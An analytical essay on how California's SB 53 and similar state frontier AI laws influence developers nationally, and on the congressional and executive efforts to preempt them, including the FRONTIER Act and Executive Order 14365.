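The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995) for how strict rules in a large market can raise standards elsewhere. His best-known example was vehicle emissions. Manufacturers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level. Vogel contrasted this with the "Delaware effect", his name for a race to the bottom.

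The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, worked out when a market's rules will spread in this way without any treaty. Her subject was the European Union, but her five conditions can apply to a state:

- Market size: companies would lose too much by leaving the market.
- Regulatory capacity: the government has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- Strict rules: the government is willing to demand more than others do, so a company that satisfies it will usually satisfy them too.
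- Targets that cannot easily move: the rule applies to something like sales to local consumers, who will not leave to avoid it, rather than to capital, which might.
- Indivisibility: a company cannot vary its product or practice by territory, or would gain too little by doing so.

California's market is large enough to make compliance worthwhile. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue sells only in the United States, and its sales in each state are proportional to that state's share of the economy. Its California revenue would be about $69 million a year, probably far more than the cost of writing a safety framework and filing reports.

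California has weaker regulatory capacity than the EU. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports but gives it no general power to impose new duties. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's main definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

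SB 53 is weakest on strictness. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. EU law's heaviest duties begin at a tenth of SB 53's threshold for training computing power, and EU law covers more kinds of harm. For a company that sells in both markets, the EU rules are therefore more demanding on most points.

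California requires more openness than the EU. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but they can publish a summary. California's SB 53 requires them to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions.

SB 53 largely meets the condition about targets that cannot move, because its duties apply to whoever trained the model, wherever the developer is based. It also comes close to meeting the condition of indivisibility, because a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, decides on safeguards and then offers the same model in every state. Building and testing a second version to avoid California's rules would cost more than complying with them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its scope by the type of model,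 with no separate rules for California's users, and people in other states can also read it once the company posts it online.

Other duties under the act are easier to confine to California. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to California's officials, so officials elsewhere learn nothing from them unless California shares the information.

Chatbot features are even easier to vary by state. SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A company could turn the reminder on for accounts in California and leave it off elsewhere. In 2018, Google similarly offered an app feature that matched selfies to museum portraits but left out Illinois and Texas, which had laws on biometric data.

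SB 53 affects AI developers nationwide mainly because compliance is inexpensive and hard to limit to California. A stricter duty to test models would also be hard to limit to California, and it would benefit people in other states more than SB 53 does.

### Did developers change their conduct because of SB 53?

Safety frameworks spread before California required them. METR traces the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more later made the same promise. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Seoul promise therefore explains much of this growth better than California's law, which Newsom signed in late September 2025.

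xAI provides the clearest sign of a response to SB 53. In August 2025 it issued xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). On 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, it followed with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which refers to the act's definition of catastrophic risk and declares that the document complies with the act. But both documents open with the same sentence and cover the same two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The law clearly affected the paperwork, which is weaker evidence that xAI began to test or protect its models differently.

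Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes much of the company's new framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

OpenAI's case shows how hard it is to separate California's influence from Europe's. OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, about five months after SB 53 took effect, to cover both SB 53 and the EU code. It had signed the code the previous summer, as CIO Dive reports. The framework's threshold for severe harm closely resembles SB 53's, but its section on harmful manipulation probably came from the EU code. SB 53 has no such category, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list of tracked risks in April 2025.

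Meta is a better test of California law's influence because it refused to sign the EU code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta among five developers that published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta had no commitments under the code to fulfill, although the EU's AI Act still applies to its products in Europe. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

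There is good evidence that SB 53 changed developers' documents, but little that it changed how they build models. Its value as a hedge may lie in keeping companies from abandoning their commitments later. Anthropic argues that the act prevents them from doing so quietly as competition intensifies. The concern is reasonable, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that AI companies kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, with the weakest record on protecting model weights.

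Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep two sets of commitments. Anthropic has its compliance framework and a separate voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which may go beyond the law. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that exceed legal requirements. Companies have a reason to leave their most ambitious promises out of the compliance framework, because California's attorney general can enforce it. SB 53's duty to justify changes publicly also doesn't cover a separate voluntary policy. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was urging Anthropic to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy.

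### When other states copy California

Newsom promoted SB 53 in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois have since borrowed most of it, and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. CSIS reports that Michigan's H.B. 4668 would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing power if its developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the past year. It would also require outside audits.

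Copying does not always raise standards, despite what Vogel's term suggests. New York weakened its own bill to match California's law. Some of what other states copied from California also originated elsewhere, such as the 10^26 threshold, which came from Biden's order. CSIS attributes the similarity of frontier AI rules in America and Europe to "coevolution", in which the same companies, experts and campaigners influenced several sets of rules at once. For example, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote California's expert report and was vice-chair of an EU working group on the code. Some states might therefore have passed similar laws without California, though probably later and in less uniform language.

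### Could developers escape by leaving?

Business groups and commentators warn that regulation could drive AI companies out of California. In *California's Economy Grows More Dependent on AI*, Joffe predicted that more technology companies might leave if the state added more AI rules or voters approved a tax on billionaires. Fan also lists competition from other states as a risk to California's lead.

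Moving an AI developer's headquarters out of California could reduce the owners' personal taxes and make it harder to sue the company there over unrelated matters. Employees who moved might lose the whistleblower protection in California's labor code. But the company would still have trained a frontier model and would probably still have Californian customers, so most of SB 53 would continue to apply. To argue strongly that California could not regulate it, the company would also have to close its Californian offices and stop serving customers there. Even then, it would face most of the same duties in New York and Illinois once their laws took effect.

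Elon Musk moved SpaceX's headquarters from California to Texas in 2024 after objecting to a California law on gender identity in schools. SpaceX later bought xAI, which still issued a new version of its safety framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June.

A company can withhold a product from a jurisdiction more easily than it can relocate. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep a forthcoming image-and-text Llama model out of the EU because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. A government can also limit who can use a model. CSIS reports that in June 2026 a federal export control directive blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

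A developer could exclude California's users by similar means, but SB 53 gives it little reason to. The act also covers internal use, so a developer that stayed in San Francisco would remain subject to it even if it sold nothing in the state. A power to shut down models, which Newsom's advisers proposed in November 2026, would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

### Should one state's voters set rules for the country?

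People in Texas and Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators, yet they use AI models that those legislators regulate. Critics of the EU make a similar complaint about its influence abroad. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) endorses the criticism that people outside Europe end up under rules that they had no part in making and that may not suit local conditions. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation of technology.

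One reply is that people outside California would have no vote without SB 53 either, because executives in San Francisco would decide how much to disclose about risks to the whole country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the act as filling a void left by Congress. If a model built in California helped someone release a biological weapon, the harm would spread beyond the state, so California's failure to regulate would also affect people who could not vote there.

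This reply is persuasive for SB 53, which requires developers to publish information that anyone can read and doesn't prevent Texans from using a model. It would be less persuasive for an emergency shutdown, since California officials could take a service away from users in the other 49 states. Supporters of California's influence must also accept that other large states can use theirs. In 2021 Texas barred the largest social media platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and it might later require AI models to answer political questions in a way that Californians dislike. Voters outside both states can seek a remedy in Congress, which represents them and can override either state.

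## Can Congress override state AI laws, and why has it not done so?

Congress can override almost any state AI law by passing a valid statute, because its power over interstate commerce easily covers AI models that companies sell across the country. California, New York and Illinois cannot word their frontier AI laws to avoid this. Those laws last only as long as Congress chooses not to override them, so the hedge depends on congressional politics.

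The Constitution limits how Congress can override state AI laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court contrasted that law with a valid 1978 statute that bars states from regulating airline fares, because the 1978 statute gives airlines a right to set fares free of state rules. A court would probably read an AI preemption law like the airline statute, as giving developers a right to work free of certain state rules, even though a ban on state AI laws might look like an order to legislatures.

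Supporters of preemption have sought since May 2025 to pass a federal statute overriding state AI laws, but every attempt has failed or stalled. Their early proposals offered the public no federal protection in place of the state laws, though later ones offered considerable protection.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

On 22 May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's budget bill, by a single vote. Section 43201(c) of that version would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Colorado could not have enforced its 2024 act against discrimination by AI systems, and no state could have enforced a frontier AI law passed before mid-2035. The section placed no safety duty on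 developers. It would also have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems.

Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. Each provision of such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, which a plain ban on state laws does not. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the moratorium so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. In theory, a state could refuse the money and keep its laws, but opponents argued that the wording also endangered each state's share of the broadband program's existing $42 billion.

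Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of Congress in late June to drop it.

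Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of singers' voices. On 29 June 2025, she and Cruz agreed to halve the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on subjects such as child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or image. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have used that wording to challenge almost any of those laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to delete the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

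That margin exaggerates the support for state AI laws. Cruz voted to delete the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Better evidence of that support is that Cruz apparently could not find a simple majority for his proposal, even though his party held 53 Senate seats. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

### A defense bill and a White House framework

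Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, so members often attach proposals to it that might fail on their own. In November Trump called for a single federal AI standard, either in that bill or a separate one. The leaders never published an agreed text, so the public could not tell which state laws it would block or what it would offer in return. Critics of the effort included two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the second failed attempt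 in Congress.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 soon afterward, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. In it, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, praised the framework's urgency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection". The framework had no legal force, so it could affect state law only if Congress turned it into a statute.

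### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For example, a state could still have punished a landlord for using an AI tool that discriminated against tenants, but could not have told the tool's developer how to train the model.

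Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would at least partly displace: AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, which covers the labeling of AI-generated content. The office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

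This time the sponsors offered federal duties in exchange. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits twice a year, and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could have set minimum standards, and whistleblowers would have been protected from retaliation. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal AI testing center, a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

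Two large technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Their support fits the theory of defensive preemption, in which companies accept federal rules to escape stricter state ones. Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored the draft. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, argued that a patchwork of fifty state laws would help China overtake the United States.

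Opposition came quickly from both parties. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Unions and consumer groups objected too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one. ARI had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state laws.

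On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The worry is reasonable because development and use are hard to separate. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to respond safely to suicidal teenagers concerns how people use a chatbot, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

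The draft also faced a procedural obstacle, since as many as eight House committees could have claimed the right to review it. Obernolte and Trahan split most of it into 11 smaller bills and put the safety rules for frontier models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. The House Science Committee approved the 11 bills that month, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined bill.

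### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from state laws. It uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires an annual compliance audit in terms very close to those of Illinois's SB 315.

The bill is stricter than any state law in several places. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The bill also changes the definition of a large developer to include any company that, over three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This would cover a well-funded start-up below the states' revenue threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so publishing a framework 30 days late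 could cost $30 million.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The organization would report to the government at least every six months. An Illinois auditor checks only whether a company has complied. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding.

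The bill omits the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Employees could report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* and the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticize the omission.

### Which state duties would Section 9(b) void?

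Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and the reporting of safety incidents. Unlike the June draft, the bill as introduced has no expiry date for this clause, so it would preempt these laws permanently, although some opponents still describe it as a three-year freeze.

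The bill does not define "new". The word could mean obligations that states create after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive but California could not tighten it. It could also mean any obligations beyond those in the federal act, whenever a state created them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports this broader reading, because it says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The words "or enforce" also support it. But courts give more weight to a statute's text than to a sponsor's summary, so the states could still argue for the narrower reading.

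The table assumes that the clause does cover existing laws.

| State duty | Effect of Section 9(b) | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Void | Yes, after one year |
| Follow the framework | Unclear, because this is not a duty to disclose | Yes, after one year |
| Publish a transparency report with a new model | Void | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Void | Yes, to the Commerce Department |
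| Send the state summaries of internal risk assessments | Void | Yes, to the Commerce Department |
| Register with New York or Illinois | Probably void | Yes, after one year |
| Undergo Illinois's annual audit | Void | Yes, after one year |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Probably survives | None |

SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. Section 9(b) would remove the duty to publish, so the duty to follow the framework might survive but have little effect.

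Savings clauses protect most other state AI policy. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California could therefore refuse to buy AI from a company that rejected an outside audit, though it could no longer require every developer to have one. AB 2013 would probably also survive, because it requires disclosure about training data, not catastrophic risk. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

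Section 9(b) does not clearly cover the strongest powers that Newsom's advisers proposed in November 2026. Emergency shutdown orders and caps on recursive self-improvement are not disclosures, audits or incident reports. To challenge a state shutdown order, a company would have to argue that it conflicted with the federal system of emergency orders. The Supreme Court has allowed such arguments even where an express preemption clause did not apply, as in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an airbag case.

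The clause is also too broad. The new federal duties apply only to companies that train models above 10^26 operations, while the ban on state incident reporting covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model. Suppose a company trained a small model on biological data, the model could help someone design a virus, and a thief stole its weights. Michigan could not pass a law requiring AI developers to report such thefts, and the federal bill would not require this company to report it. The Commerce Department could widen this gap, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

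The bill would also leave a temporary gap between state and federal rules. State duties would end as soon as the president signed it, because Section 9 has no delayed start. If that happened in January 2027, no law in the country would require a developer to publish a safety framework until January 2028. The Commerce Department would also have up to 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute considers the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements are ready.

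Even after the act took full effect, a hostile administration could weaken it without asking Congress to repeal it. The duty to hire a verification organization starts a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with the capacity to do the work, so officials could postpone the duty by licensing nobody. An under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would be in charge. Federal prosecutors could decline to sue, and states could not fall back on the duties that Section 9(b) had displaced.

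The bill does let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties themselves, which would limit this danger. National banks' customers had much less help from their states after 2004. But attorneys general would opt in under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write, so the department might block them by writing none. And if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement could then end it.

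### Floor preemption after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their vote. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, with Hakeem Jeffries in line to become speaker of the House.

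On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would use floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

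The election explains much of this change. Trahan needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the old House, and the Republicans wanted a ceiling. Democrats can pass a bill without them in the new House, and several leading Democrats on AI had rejected the June draft.

A federal floor would preserve the hedge by letting more protective state laws stand, but someone would have to decide which laws those are, and that is not always obvious. Illinois protects any employee who reports a violation, which the July version of the federal bill does not. Yet Illinois requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal bill covers some smaller ones. If courts compared each duty separately, Illinois could keep its whistleblower rules even if its audit requirement were preempted. If they compared the two laws as a whole, a weak provision might cause a strong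 one to be preempted too.

Trump may also veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all Democrats voted to override, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

Republicans keep control of Congress until the new members take their seats, and the annual defense bill gives them one more chance to pass preemption before then. As of 1 December, the AI proposals for the bill that Lau and colleagues describe concerned exports of advanced chips to China, not preemption. Negotiators had not yet published a final text, so they could still add preemption.

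### Support for the states, or a dispute over terms?

Congress may have left state AI laws alone because many politicians believe states should have the power to make them. Opposition to preemption extends well beyond Democrats. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, signed the letter from the 203 lawmakers after the White House had helped to defeat his frontier AI bill. A week after the letter, he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Some opponents reject preemption of state authority over AI on any terms, including Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions.

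But most of the evidence suggests that opponents objected to what they would get in return for preemption. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal protection and could not win a majority in a Republican Senate. Once the sponsors offered binding duties, they attracted Democratic cosponsors. After they narrowed the preemption clause, they also gained the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft. Polling fits this explanation. Hendrix cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People with that view could be satisfied with either a strong federal law or strong state ones.

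A debate on 1 December showed that much of the disagreement is negotiable. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Fiefia defended state rules on children's safety, deepfakes and fraud but accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Matt Schruers of CCIA said the industry wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

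Even Fiefia, a strong defender of state authority, would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, which makes the frontier AI laws especially vulnerable. The FRONTIER Act would displace these laws while sparing most other state AI laws. If the parties do strike a bargain, the states are most likely to give up the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Trahan's proposed federal floor would let them keep the stricter duties, but she has not yet persuaded her Republican co-author to support it.

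For the next two years, each party can probably block the other's version of a federal AI law. Democrats can keep a federal ceiling on state rules from reaching a vote, and Trump can veto a federal floor that states could exceed. State laws remain in force during the deadlock, though a serious AI incident could give both parties a reason to settle quickly.

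## What can a president do against state AI laws without Congress?

On 11 December 2025, days after Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The order itself has not voided any state law, but the administration has helped halt one in court and opposed a Utah bill that later died.

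### The administration's case

In his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He also accuses states of making developers build ideological bias into their models, and gives Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as the example. At the signing, he spoke mostly about competition with China. He said AI companies need one source of approval and "can't go to 50 different sources" (Missoula Current).

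One reasonable argument for acting before Congress does is that, if a national standard is coming, every state law that takes effect in the meantime makes companies build compliance systems they may soon have to replace. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, adds that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. If so, consumers would keep some protection even without AI-specific laws.

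These arguments fit the frontier AI laws poorly. The heaviest duties in those laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes most start-ups. The laws don't tell developers what their models should output, and general consumer law doesn't require a developer to tell the government when it loses control of a model. The order also targets state duties before any federal ones exist to replace them. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary from the research group LawAI, concludes that the order's main goal is to eliminate state laws, despite its title.

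A draft of the executive order that leaked in November 2025 criticized California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Trump signed a version without either passage. Bullock took this as a small concession, and thought it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would target SB 53.

### Why an order cannot void a state law

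A president can displace a state law only by using a power that the Constitution or Congress has provided. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate, and had called for American courts to review their convictions. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused because its own rules barred one prisoner's late claim. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, even though Bush was acting in foreign affairs, where presidents have unusually broad powers. Trump's order mostly concerns interstate commerce, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

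A formal agreement with another country can give a president more power over state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose their Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other governments. Trump's order on AI cites no such agreement.

The order tells officials to use the powers they already have and, as Bullock points out, doesn't claim to preempt any state law itself. Each of its measures is therefore only as strong as the statute or constitutional rule it relies on.

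### Lawsuits against states

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to all Department of Justice employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Trump's order had made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility". Bondi chaired it, according to MLex's *Bondi stands up AI Litigation Task Force at US DOJ* (2026).

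The order suggests two main grounds for suing. One is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Perault and Ramaswamy had made that case for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), arguing that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Bullock expects the argument to fail against the frontier AI laws, which do not favor in-state companies over out-of-state ones.

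The other ground is that existing federal regulations already preempt the state law. Bullock thinks this argument is also unlikely to succeed, because so few federal regulations deal with AI. Affected companies could have brought such cases without the Justice Department's help, but as of December 2025 he knew of none that had challenged the most prominent state laws.

In its first case, in April 2026, the Task Force joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI act. The state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom calls this a victory in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), but because Colorado consented, the Task Force got the pause without having to prove its case. Jung also warns that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department will have more difficulty where no company has sued first.

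Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October 2026. The new task force took over the group's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six functions for it. Only one mentions the old group's work, and most concern crime and the misuse of AI. Stephen Weiss, one of the new leaders, also wants to press companies to maintain internal safeguards. The department can still sue states, but the team that used to work only on that now has several other duties.

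A change of president can also end these lawsuits. The Justice Department dropped its case against California's net neutrality law in February 2021, less than three weeks after Biden took office.

### The missing list and the broadband money

Trump gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any law that required models to "alter their truthful outputs", or that might force developers to disclose information in a way that violated the First Amendment. The disclosure criterion could cover all three frontier AI laws, since each requires companies to publish safety information. Commerce had not published the list by 22 June, according to Jung, and apparently still had not by late November.

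The delay matters because other parts of the order depend on the list. One of these is the plan to deny states money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, distributes the money. About $21 billion will remain after states pay for their planned networks, partly because the Trump administration drove construction costs down. States had hoped to spend much of it on related purposes such as job training and telehealth. Trump ordered Commerce to deny these "non-deployment" funds to any state with a listed law, as far as federal law allows.

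Federal law may not allow a president to withhold BEAD broadband money from states because of their AI laws. Congress controls federal spending and may attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold a small share of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But the Court required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and an agency may add only conditions that Congress has authorized. Congress did not tie BEAD money to AI policy when it created the program, and the Senate rejected such a link when it removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

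The order's stated connection is that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a law that makes OpenAI publish a safety framework doesn't hinder a company laying cable in rural Illinois.

States have already won a similar case. The Department of Transportation tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending. A BEAD lawsuit would be harder to win. Congress exempted the program's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. For suits under the BEAD statute, Congress also allowed courts to overturn decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States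 could argue that this restriction doesn't protect an agency acting outside its authority, but Bullock describes that exception as narrow.

So far the administration has mostly kept states waiting. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told the House in June that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the agency explained only how states could use some of the broadband money for more construction. Guidance still to come must specify which states will lose funds over AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Six senators, including two Republicans, wrote at the end of September to demand an answer.

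The threat is more serious for some states than others. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million waiting. *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* (Clark) reports that Illinois can already spend almost 80 percent of its allocation on construction. That leaves about $209 million at risk, roughly the same amount as in New Hampshire, but Illinois has about nine times as many people.

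Bullock cites two commentators who predicted that small conservative states would need the money while rich ones like California could refuse it. A recent dispute casts some doubt on the prediction about rich states. Condition 50 of NTIA's November 2025 grant terms restricts states from enforcing certain laws on broadband prices, service terms and net neutrality against providers that receive BEAD money. The restriction lasts 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). Consumer groups urged Newsom to turn down $1.42 billion unless NTIA removed the condition (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*).

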